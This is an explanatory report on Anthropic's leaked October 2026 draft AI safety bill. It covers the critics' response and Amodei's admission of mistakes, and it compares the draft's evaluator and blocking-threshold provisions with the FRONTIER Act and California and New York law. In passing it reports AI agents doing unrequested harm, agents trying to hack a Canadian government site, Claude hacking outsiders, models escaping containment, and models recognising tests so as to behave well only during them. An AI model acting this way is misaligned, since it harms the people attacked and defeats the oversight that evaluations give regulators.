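# Dario Amodei's admission of safety mistakes and Anthropic's leaked AI bill, October 2026

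## What happened in October 2026?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has for years presented itself as the developer most serious about the dangers of AI. In October 2026, AI safety advocates turned against it over a federal AI safety bill it had drafted. Its staff had been showing the draft to members of Congress, and the news outlet Politico published the text on 16 October. Critics found it weaker than a bill that two members of the House had introduced in July. Within five days, the argument had spread from the draft's wording to the company's overall conduct.

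Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 21 October in a long post on X to one of the critics, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. He agreed that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Amodei took responsibility for three things Anthropic could have handled better: the draft bill, a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders, and a remark that nobody can do safety from second place. He defended the rest, including the company's spending on computing power and the changes to its safety policy, and argued that its costly decisions in favour of safety far outweighed Calvin's list.

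### The company and the moment

Amodei was vice president of research at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, until he left in 2021 to start Anthropic, as Afifi-Sabet (2026) recounts in *'Either you betray your values, or you become irrelevant'*. According to Lawfare, he left because he feared that OpenAI did not take the downsides of AI seriously enough. Anthropic openly describes AI as potentially one of the most dangerous technologies in history. It builds AI anyway, on the bet that powerful systems are coming regardless and that it is better for safety-minded developers to be among those who make them.

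That bet concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) describes the bet's political side, which is that a company at the front of the field gets a say in Washington and can use it to argue for rules that match the risk. A weak proposal from another AI company would have surprised few people, but Anthropic's bore directly on the reason the company gives for existing.

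The draft grew out of work that Anthropic had published in June 2026. That month Amodei wrote in a policy essay that governments' early steps on AI were "at least a year out of step" with the technology, and Anthropic released its Advanced AI Framework, a set of policy proposals that included a government power to block dangerous models. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that the company was also fighting the Pentagon in court over its blacklisting as a supply chain risk and preparing to sell shares to the public. Congress, meanwhile, was negotiating a deal that would trade new online safety rules for preemption, under which federal law would override state AI laws and states could no longer enforce them.

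The politics of AI then changed quickly. Hashim describes a summer of "rogue AI incidents", in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, with access to real computer systems) did harmful things nobody had asked them to do. In July, more than 1,100 AI workers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools for slowing automated AI development. By August, public reaction against AI was growing, according to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026), and some people blamed it partly on Amodei's warnings about lost jobs and concentrated power. He rejected the blame but granted that AI firms "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world", and he endorsed a central regulator modelled on FINRA, the body that polices American stockbrokers.

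In September Amodei went further and called for a slowdown. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reported him saying that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong", if developers spent it on alignment (the work of making models act as people intend). Anthropic's draft bill came to light a month later, eighteen days before the midterm elections for Congress on 3 November, and readers compared it with his public plea for caution.

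### Friday 16 October: the draft becomes public

Politico based its report on three people with knowledge of the lobbying, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). Nobody has since disputed the report's substance. The bill's full text soon became public, and Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own. A spokesperson told Reuters that the draft represented the proposals in the Advanced AI Framework.

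Most of the attention went to a provision that allowed the government to block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's controls.

The Commerce Department would have run the system. Independent evaluators would register with the department and periodically assess each lab's models and safety practices. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell Commerce. To halt the model, Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia for a blocking order. The draft barred every other federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model's development or use.

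The document Anthropic circulated was a discussion draft, though it is widely described as a bill before Congress. Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, and until one does, no committee can take it up and neither the House nor the Senate can vote on it. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains in its commentary on another AI proposal that a discussion draft is a text not yet introduced, which its sponsors circulate to start a conversation and collect feedback, without expecting it to become law as it stands. Anthropic also blurred the distinction, since its statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) begins with the words "This bill".

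That distinction is real, but it excuses less than it might seem to, because a discussion draft can turn into a bill within weeks, and language that a well-connected company hands to congressional offices may end up in someone else's bill. The proposal LawAI was discussing came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill preempting state AI laws. Trahan wrote that she changed her mind after the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cyberattack abilities. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* described their draft as combining independent safety audits and incident reporting with a three-year preemption of state laws on model development. It appeared as a discussion draft in June, and in July they introduced it as the FRONTIER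 Act, which critics would later use as the standard for judging Anthropic's text.

The second shorthand is "50 deaths". The threshold also counts serious injuries, so a foreseeable and imminent cyberattack that would kill nobody but seriously injure 51 people would meet it. Bloomberg's summary, "killing or injuring", is slightly too broad because it omits "seriously". The test concerns a risk, so it could be met before anyone was hurt. Much of the later dispute was about how soon and how certain that risk would have to be.

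### The weekend, and Anthropic's first answer

Critics responded quickly. Calvin wrote that the draft made him "viscerally angry" and that it would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is under existing law. He works for Encode, which campaigns for AI safety legislation; reports describe him as either its general counsel or its chief strategy officer. Charlie Bullock of LawAI objected that the draft did not require evaluators to be licensed, so they would compete to offer labs the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Mowshowitz published a long analysis on the Saturday. Others complained that the draft would override state laws without giving Commerce a way to tighten the federal rules later.

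These critics also saw strengths in the draft. Hashim, whose article appeared on Monday 19 October, said its provisions on company security, failures to contain a model and the risks of automating AI research were better than those in the FRONTIER Act. Mowshowitz also called it stronger in some ways and weaker in others. They judged the draft weak on balance, mostly because of how hard it would be to stop a model.

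Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered on Sunday 18 October, also on X. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes his statement at length and calls it the closest thing to an official response. Cimino began by saying that Anthropic had been promoting the ideas in its framework for months, that federal policymakers wanted to see them as a bill, and that the company had therefore shared a version in legislative language with a small number of offices. He said the draft did not contain everything Anthropic hoped to see in law, and that some ideas, such as those in Amodei's September essay on pacing, were too new for anyone to have worked out how to legislate them.

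He then addressed the main complaints. He said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised that Anthropic would revise it. He said the threshold came straight from California law, but thought it was probably time to reconsider it. He conceded least on the court procedure, defending a meaningful burden of proof as a guard against abuse of government power while accepting that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power.

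Mowshowitz was not persuaded by the account of the draft's origins. He argued that everyone understands a circulated bill falls short of its author's ideal, but that it still shows what the author is asking for, and other people will treat it as a starting point for compromise. His argument seems right, though incomplete. Cimino's explanation accounts for the draft's omissions, but it accounts less well for provisions such as the ban on any other agency suspending a model, because somebody had to choose to write those.

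### From the draft to the company

Calvin replied on 19 October that Anthropic was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue (quoted in *I take responsibility*, Constantin, 2026). He was now asking what kind of company Anthropic was, and he listed nine pieces of evidence. The last was the draft bill. The others included an in-house chip team, deals for $500 billion in computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a new version of the company's safety policy that dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own.

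The dispute over legislative drafting reached the chief executive because it had widened in this way. Anthropic could fix the preemption clause by rewriting it, but it also needed to answer the charge that the clause was part of a pattern, and its head of federal affairs was poorly placed to do that. By Tuesday 20 October, the backlash was itself in the news. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described a company "long seen as the safety-promoting frontier lab" that was now on the defensive. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the promised rewrite.

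Amodei published his post early on Wednesday 21 October, and it had more than 800,000 views that day, according to Constantin. In the opening paragraph, he thanked Calvin, called himself a fan of Calvin's investigative work, and said that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost daily. He made the admission in a single sentence at the end of that paragraph: "some of the examples you cite were mistakes by Anthropic".

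Amodei then disagreed with Calvin, writing that much of what Calvin objected to followed from a strategy Anthropic had held for years, which Amodei calls the "race to the top." The idea is that a company that builds AI responsibly raises the standard for the whole industry, and does so far more effectively if its models are among the best. He countered Calvin's nine items with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. These included supporting SB 53, California's 2025 law on large AI developers, and delaying the general release of its Mythos-class models by about four months. He wrote that he was proud of this record and stood by it.

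The post did not settle how the draft came to be worded as it was. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that Amodei addressed this on 7 December. He said that he had not read the text himself. He also said that some congressional offices had asked for language, and that his team had gone beyond its task by producing a complete document, with wording on preemption that was too broad. He added that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed and that he would take part in its lobbying in person over the coming months.

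## What did Anthropic's draft bill require, and how did it differ from the FRONTIER Act?

The draft bill, which Amodei said he had not read, is 37 pages long and unfinished. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that every page is marked "Privileged & Confidential" and carries a note saying the draft was last edited on 29 September 2026. The findings section, where Congress would explain why it is legislating, is empty. The title was also undecided, though one candidate was the AEGIS Act (Artificial Intelligence Evaluation, Governance, and Incident Safety). Penalty amounts and some deadlines are blank or in brackets, so it is unclear whether the fines would have been heavy or light.

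The rules on outside evaluators were more developed, and critics could compare them with both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's own June proposal.

### From the June framework to the draft

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposed obligations for the companies that build the most capable models and public investments to help society withstand a biological or cyber attack. The draft bill grew out of the obligations. Anthropic wanted developers to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over an AI system, and automated research and development that could speed up or worsen the other three. Developers would publish the results, let outsiders check them, and answer to a government agency.

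In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Cimino called the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language", which is fair for much of the text. The draft kept the June framework's threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training a model, and its revenue figure of $500 million. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) lists duties to write a safety framework, publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents. All of these duties have counterparts in the June framework. The framework referred only to "an Agency", while the draft named the Commerce Department. The framework also gave lawmakers several options for stopping a dangerous model, and the draft used one of them, a lawsuit brought by the agency.

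The proposals missing from the draft mostly concerned evaluators. In June Anthropic had warned of "evaluator shopping", in which developers choose the evaluator that will demand the least and judge them most generously. It suggested that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and that highly rated ones be assigned to developers at random, particularly when the stakes were high. It also raised the possibility of licensing evaluators and paying them from a common industry fund. Under the draft, the developer picked its evaluator and could pay it directly, and the evaluator certified itself.

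Anthropic had presented most of these remedies as options, using words such as "could" and "exploring", so a bill without them does not contradict the framework. The omission is still hard to explain, because Anthropic had identified the danger in its own policy paper and then circulated a text that left out the main protections against it. Cimino's explanation that some ideas were too new may well hold for Amodei's September proposals, but not for licensing auditors, because the FRONTIER Act had contained a detailed licensing scheme since July.

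### What a lab would have had to do

The draft would have applied to any company that had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, or had started to. The count included later fine-tuning and other material changes to the model, so a company could not stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Rijo describes a two-tier structure that uses the revenue test to identify the largest developers. The Next Web estimated in June that the framework's thresholds would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and potentially Meta.

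A company in that group would have had to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and controls catastrophic risks, and a transparency report with each new frontier model. It would also have had to hire an independent evaluator registered with Commerce to assess its practices and models every 180 days. Stanciuc reported that the company could pay the evaluator, provided that the payment did not depend on the result. The evaluator would have had 72 hours to report any imminent risk to Commerce.

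Repeating the evaluation twice a year is one of the better features of this design. A returning evaluator can ask what happened to the problems it raised last time and can catch changes the company made after release, which a single inspection before release would miss. Regular access would also matter to the government because, as Mowshowitz noted, the evaluator would probably be its only way to see what happens inside the lab.

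The draft went beyond evaluation, and Hashim, otherwise a severe critic, preferred it to the FRONTIER Act in some of these other areas, including company security. In the June framework, Anthropic had asked for a security programme that covered the whole environment in which a company develops its models and was built to withstand both outside attackers and disloyal staff. Companies would hire or assign people to try to break in, then report to the agency the kinds of weakness they found and how far they had fixed them. The concern is that a thief who copies a model can run it without any of the developer's safeguards.

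The draft also addressed the risks of automated AI research and containment failure, in which a model escapes the systems meant to contain it. Both dangers can arise inside a company before it releases the model. A lab might use a powerful model for months to design its successor while the public sees only an older product, and a law triggered only by public release would not cover that work.

### The FRONTIER Act

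The FRONTIER Act, which critics contrasted with Anthropic's draft, began as part of a much larger proposal. On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), it ran to 269 pages and would also have given a formal legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that develops voluntary standards. On 23 July, the two representatives and four colleagues from both parties introduced the part on frontier oversight as a separate bill. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes seven weeks from discussion draft to introduced bill as fast for Congress on any subject.

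The sponsors had used those weeks to collect comments. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, one sponsor, California Democrat Scott Peters, credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving the text. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Anthropic was therefore showing its own text to congressional offices while a bipartisan bill on the same subject awaited committee action.

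The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), divides developers into three tiers, with duties that accumulate:

- Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a transparency report when it releases the model, and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish and follow a safety framework. Each year it must hire an outside auditor to check that it does.
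- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also retain an evaluator licensed by Commerce. The bill calls these bodies independent verification organisations.

The annual auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company could pass by promising very little. The licensed evaluator judges whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This test is loose, because two honest evaluators could value the same model's benefits very differently.

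Licensed evaluators must report at least every six months. They send each report to Commerce and the company at the same time, so the company cannot negotiate the wording before the government sees it. The company then has 14 days to say how it will fix any problems, and the evaluator has seven more days to say whether the fixes are adequate. Commerce can order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

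The main differences from Anthropic's draft are these:

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation applies to | Developers above 10²⁵ operations that meet a $500 million revenue test | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Evaluator standards | Registration with Commerce; evaluators certify themselves | A licence from Commerce, which must revoke it on listed grounds |
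| Evaluator access | Assessment of the lab and its models every 180 days | Unredacted materials, records, staff and systems on request; reports at least every six months |
| Security | Company security protocols, which Hashim prefers to FRONTIER's | The safety framework must cover the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model); Commerce sets minimum requirements |
| Rulemaking | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model | Commerce sets binding minimum rules for safety frameworks, evaluators and assessments |

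The draft does better on the first row. A company that takes in $1 billion and spends $3 billion on AI each year would have $3 billion in revenue and $9 billion in spending over three years. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would need a safety framework and an annual audit but no licensed evaluator. It would easily exceed the draft's revenue threshold, and the draft's compute threshold is also a tenth of the Act's. Critics focused on how good the evaluators would be and said less about how many companies would have to hire one.

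The FRONTIER Act sets a stricter deadline for reporting an imminent risk. Both texts give an evaluator 72 hours, but the FRONTIER Act counts from when the evaluator determines that the risk exists, while the draft, according to Politico, counts from when the assessment is completed. If an evaluator found in the first week of a six-week assessment that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the FRONTIER Act would require it to tell Commerce within three days. Under the draft, it could wait another five weeks.

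The two bills are closer on automated research than Hashim's praise for the draft suggests. The FRONTIER Act does not name automated research among the causes of catastrophic risk and has no separate provision on it. But the Act requires large developers to send Commerce a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months, and its licensed evaluators must also cover internal use. A company using a model to build the next one would therefore have to account for that use.

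### Would the evaluators go easy on the labs?

Bullock objected that unlicensed auditors would "inevitably" compete to be cheap and undemanding. They would be competing for the labs' business, and the people an audit is meant to protect would have no part in choosing the auditor.

To illustrate the incentive with invented numbers, suppose a lab pays an evaluator $4 million a year for two assessments. The evaluator thinks the lab is 10% likely to go elsewhere next time after a friendly report and 50% likely after a harsh one. Writing the harsh report instead of the friendly one therefore costs the evaluator an expected $1.6 million in revenue the following year. A rival may also offer to do the job in two weeks instead of six, with fewer interviews and no requests to see unreleased models.

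The draft's payment rule does not address these pressures. It forbids paying an evaluator $2 million for a pass and nothing for a fail. In the example, the lab pays $2 million either way, so both sides obey the rule. The pressure comes from the next contract and from the initial choice of evaluator, which is made before there is a result for payment to depend on. TechCrunch, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, similarly said it was "not clear" how the system would keep payments from influencing the evaluation.

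The FRONTIER Act uses the same payment rule for its annual audits, and the auditors need no licence either. They must show competence, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other, but the company still chooses and pays them. Bullock's argument also applies to this part of the FRONTIER Act. The damage would be smaller, because the auditor answers a narrower question and a licensed evaluator also examines the largest companies.

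Under licensing, a lenient evaluator risks losing its licence. To get one, it must submit its methods to Commerce, which has to find that they are adequate and that the evaluator is independent of the AI industry. Commerce must withdraw the licence if models the evaluator verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and the company failed to fix it. The evaluator in the example above would then have to weigh the $1.6 million against the risk of losing all its clients at once. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed the bill partly because the government can revoke a licence when a verifier's work proves inadequate.

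"Inevitably" is still too strong. Only a handful of companies would need evaluators, and some might want a strict one, because a clean report from a body known to be soft would persuade nobody. Anthropic's framework also called for evaluators to publish their reviews and be largely free to voice concerns, which would let outsiders spot a lazy assessment. But these pressures work best on companies that care about their reputation for safety, and a law on catastrophic risk also has to account for companies that don't.

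Licensing also has weaknesses. Very large developers would still choose among the licensed evaluators, so they could still shop for a lenient one that met Commerce's minimum standard. The bill also shields licensed evaluators from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless their wilful misconduct kills or seriously injures someone, which removes a threat that keeps other professions careful. Its sponsors evidently saw that evaluators might lose their independence. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a yearly report to Congress on the market for evaluators and their independence from the industry.

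The scheme also depends on an office that can tell a good evaluator from a bad one. Another LessWrong post criticizes the bill on this point under the title *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The bill gives the licensing power to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a position it establishes in a line of its definitions. If that office had few staff and little expertise, it might approve nearly every evaluator, and the result would look much like Anthropic's register.

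Even so, Bullock was right about the main point. Nothing in Anthropic's draft would have penalized an evaluator for being lenient, and its one related rule dealt with an unusually crude form of bribery.

### Rules that Commerce could update

Congress usually sets a law's goals and leaves the technical details to an agency by giving it rulemaking power, which lets it issue binding rules without a new act of Congress. The draft gave Commerce no such power over evaluators or over what counts as a safe model. Hashim called the result "remarkably rigid", and Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, argued that a law that overrides state rules should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time".

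The minimum standard in Anthropic's draft could not rise without another vote in Congress. Suppose that evaluators across the industry rely on a test for dangerous behaviour, and that newer models learn to recognise it and behave well during it. A good evaluator would replace the test, which the draft allowed, but nobody would have had the power to make a careless evaluator do the same, and the careless one might charge less. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could change its minimum requirements for assessments, and it must revoke an evaluator's licence if technical change has made the evaluator's methods obsolete.

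Anthropic's own statements make the gap look worse. When it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, Anthropic argued that regulators should be able to update their rules as AI advances. In its June framework, it said more cautiously that agency rulemaking could help keep guidance current. Hashim pointed out that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had recently said full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human help, might come in 2027. A company that expects AI to change that fast has strong reasons to want a regulator that can respond without waiting for a new act of Congress.

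Rulemaking would not be quick by the standards of AI either. Commerce would have to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and then issue a final version, and the FRONTIER Act gives it 180 days to produce the first set of rules. Commerce may raise the thresholds that decide which companies and models the law covers, but may not lower them. That could become a problem, because Anthropic warned in its framework that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time. If it fell below 10²⁶ operations, Commerce could not lower the threshold in response, whereas the lower threshold in Anthropic's draft would still cover some of the models that the FRONTIER Act missed.

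There is a serious case for limiting what an agency can do. In June 2026 the Trump administration placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company blocked access to them for all users. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the government had effectively shut the models down without public explanation. According to Bot Mutiny, Politico reported that the decision was made "in a whirlwind series of phone calls" between officials and company executives. After that experience, a company might reasonably fear a Commerce Department that could rewrite the definition of a safe model. Officials could also punish a disfavoured company by refusing licences to evaluators who clear its models.

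Anthropic's June framework had addressed such abuses by pairing rulemaking with "procedural, judicial, and structural" safeguards. It suggested that the agency act only on specified violations, treat companies with similar models alike, and face fast review in court. These safeguards would limit an agency's discretion but preserve its power to update rules. The draft took the strictest precaution by omitting that power.

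The export controls are also weak evidence against rulemaking, because officials imposed them without the public proposal and comment period that rulemaking requires. A hostile administration could still write bad rules, but it would have to do so in the open, and companies could challenge them before they took effect. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, sees another advantage in the Act's design. Commerce would set the criteria for licences and leave the detailed judgements to specialist evaluators, stepping in only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would then have few routine occasions to target a particular company.

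Cimino made a partial concession to the critics, saying that Anthropic would make it clearer that states keep an important role in setting standards for independent evaluators. This would let states raise the minimum, and California might well do so. But a lab's evaluator could then face different requirements in different states, and Anthropic had wanted a federal law in order to have common national standards.

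## Where did the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion come from, and was it too high?

Anthropic's bill would have let the government stop a dangerous model only if the danger met the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Anthropic took these numbers from California law, which uses them to define the dangers a company must plan for and report. It also required the danger to be imminent, which California's definition does not. That requirement raised the bar more than the number 50 did.

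### The wording of the test

Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), which closely follows Politico's account, gives the fullest version of the test. To get a blocking order, Commerce would have had to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from one of the three listed causes. A risk is foreseeable if someone can explain in advance how the model would lead to the harm, and "imminent" ordinarily means the harm is about to happen.

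A danger must meet all of these conditions to pass the test. Either casualties or damage can satisfy the size condition, but the two cannot be combined. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) joked that causing $999 million of damage and killing 49 people "isn't really a problem". That disaster would fall just short on both measures, but two serious injuries on top of the 49 deaths would be enough to meet the threshold.

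### How the numbers reached the draft

The numbers go back to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed an early version, which dealt with models that had a "hazardous capability", meaning they could make certain harms significantly easier to cause. These harms included a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that caused mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and at least $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human.

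The version that lawmakers passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), used the term "critical harm" and kept the $500 million threshold, adjusted yearly for inflation. Mass casualties from a cyberattack and "other grave harms" of comparable severity now counted too. The bill did not define "mass casualties", so a developer could not have known whether 20 deaths were enough.

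California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, this time with a specific number of casualties. A California State Assembly analysis from that summer describes a bill covering the death or serious injury of more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. By September, a later Assembly analysis gave the casualty figure as more than 50 people, with the $1 billion unchanged. The law's opening findings, where the legislature sets out its reasons, do not explain either number.

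New York's figure also fell from 100 to 50. The RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul then reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes her compromise with the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, which replaced much of the text with California's but kept several of the original provisions. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, but adds that a fall in share value does not count as damage. Enforcement begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's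 *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Cimino's defence that the threshold came from California law was therefore right about the numbers, and he could have cited New York as well. He was less right about the rest of the test. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the statute, which defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk". "Material" means roughly that the risk is big enough to matter, and it sets no deadline. The statute's list of causes is also longer than the draft's:

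| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) and the amended RAISE Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | "Mass casualties", undefined | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than 50 killed or seriously injured |
| Damage | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion, from a single incident | More than $1 billion |
| Kind of risk | Unreasonable | Foreseeable and material | Foreseeable and imminent |
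| Causes | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model with limited oversight; comparable harms | The same four kinds of weapon; cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model without human oversight; escape from control | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; escape from control |
| What the test decides | Whether a developer may release a model | What a developer must plan for and report | When a court may stop a model |

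If a model could give expert help with a nerve agent that might kill 500 people, SB 53 would require its developer to plan for that danger. The draft would have given Commerce no grounds to go to court, because its shorter list left out chemical weapons such as nerve agents.

### The same number in a different kind of rule

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk determines what a large developer must write about, but the law gives no one the power to block a model. The developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces such risks, summarise its assessments when it releases a model, and send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in 2025, it said the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed.

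Suppose a company thinks that a model could help someone attack a hospital network, and that a successful attack would kill or seriously injure about 70 people. SB 53 would not have required the company to cover this scenario under the threshold of 100 in the summer 2025 version, but it does under the threshold of 50. The change adds some staff time and a few more pages to the framework. Under the draft, the same change from 100 to 50 would let the government take the model away from all its users, if the other conditions were met.

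This difference gives some support to Anthropic's side. Planning for a danger that turns out to be unreal wastes little, while a mistaken blocking order could interrupt the work of millions of people and cost a company billions, so it is reasonable to want stronger evidence before blocking a model. But setting the threshold too high is also worse for blocking than for planning. A company may still plan for dangers below a planning threshold, and many would, but the government can't stop a model whose dangers fall below the blocking threshold.

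SB 1047 is the closer precedent because it would have restricted release. It would have barred developers from making a model available if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, a standard that a risk can meet long before it is imminent. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue.

SB 53 uses the word "imminent" in its rules on reporting. A developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures anyone. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, even to one person, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. For harm to more than 50 people, SB 53 requires only that the risk be material, while the draft required it to be imminent.

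### Four cases

A cyberattack that would kill 30 people and seriously injure 25 meets the threshold under the natural reading of "killing or seriously injuring more than 50", which adds the two groups together for a total of 55. With only 20 serious injuries, the total would be exactly 50 and the attack would not meet the threshold.

The harder problem is that Commerce would have to make this forecast before the attack. Its experts might estimate anything from 20 to 80 casualties, depending on how quickly hospitals could restore their systems, and the test as reported does not specify how likely a total above 50 must be. Waiting for an attack would not solve the problem, because past casualties would count only as evidence about the next attack. However many people had died, Commerce might have no case left if the developer had since fixed the fault.

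**A 2% chance of an engineered pathogen that kills 100,000 people** amounts to 2,000 expected deaths, or 40 times the threshold. The harm is foreseeable and its cause is on the list. Whether it is imminent depends on what "imminent" describes. If it means that the risk is already present, the case qualifies as soon as the model is available to people who might misuse it. If it means that the attack is about to happen, Commerce would need something like evidence of a plot.

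The second reading can produce strange results. If the 2% is spread evenly over five years, the chance of an attack in any one week is less than one in ten thousand, and the expected deaths for that week are about eight. A judge who asked what was about to happen would see a small danger every week until the attack came. The same judge could readily block a model that was 90% likely to enable a cyberattack next Tuesday that would seriously injure 60 people and kill nobody. Under SB 53 the pathogen risk would count, because a 2% chance of 100,000 deaths is material on any sensible reading.

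If AI agents tricked 300,000 people out of an average of $3,000 each, the total loss would be $900 million, which is $100 million below the threshold. Even a loss of $1.1 billion would probably not qualify, because the draft's list of causes does not include fraud. Commerce could try to argue that the frauds were cyberattacks or that the agents had evaded their developer's controls, but an agent following a paying criminal's instructions has not escaped human control.

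SB 53 lists theft, including theft by false pretence, if a model commits it without meaningful human oversight. It also requires the damage to come from a single incident, and 300,000 separate frauds probably don't count as one. SB 1047 would have dealt with the case best, because its threshold was $500 million and it covered property loss from criminal conduct by a model with limited human oversight. Lawmakers halved the casualty threshold during 2025, but the later laws' $1 billion damage threshold is twice the one in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed.

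In October 2026 the research firm Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to break into a Canadian government website, according to a report by the Canadian broadcaster CBC cited in *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Transluce said the attempt failed, and Canada said there was no indication that the agents had compromised its systems. The tactics resembled earlier activity that Transluce had attributed to OpenAI, but the firm was not confident that OpenAI was behind this attempt.

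The attempted hack falls under a listed cause, but it hurt nobody and did no known damage. To block the model, Commerce would have had to argue that agents willing to attack this site would soon attack something that more than 50 lives depended on. Commerce would also have needed to know whose model it was. SB 53 would probably not have required a report either, unless the agents had deceived their developer to get around its controls. The vetoed SB 1047 came closer to covering such near misses, because its reportable incidents included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

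### Was the bar too high?

Mowshowitz thinks the threshold was too high, although he presents it as the result of years of bargaining. People worried about AI wanted low thresholds and the industry wanted high ones. He argues that complaints about the high threshold were just as valid when California was writing its law, but opponents could then answer them with nightmare scenarios about what a lower one might cover. He believes the balance of power has since changed, partly because there are now real incidents to examine, such as the one involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On this view, the threshold was a concession that safety advocates made in 2025, and Anthropic offered it again in 2026 when it no longer had to.

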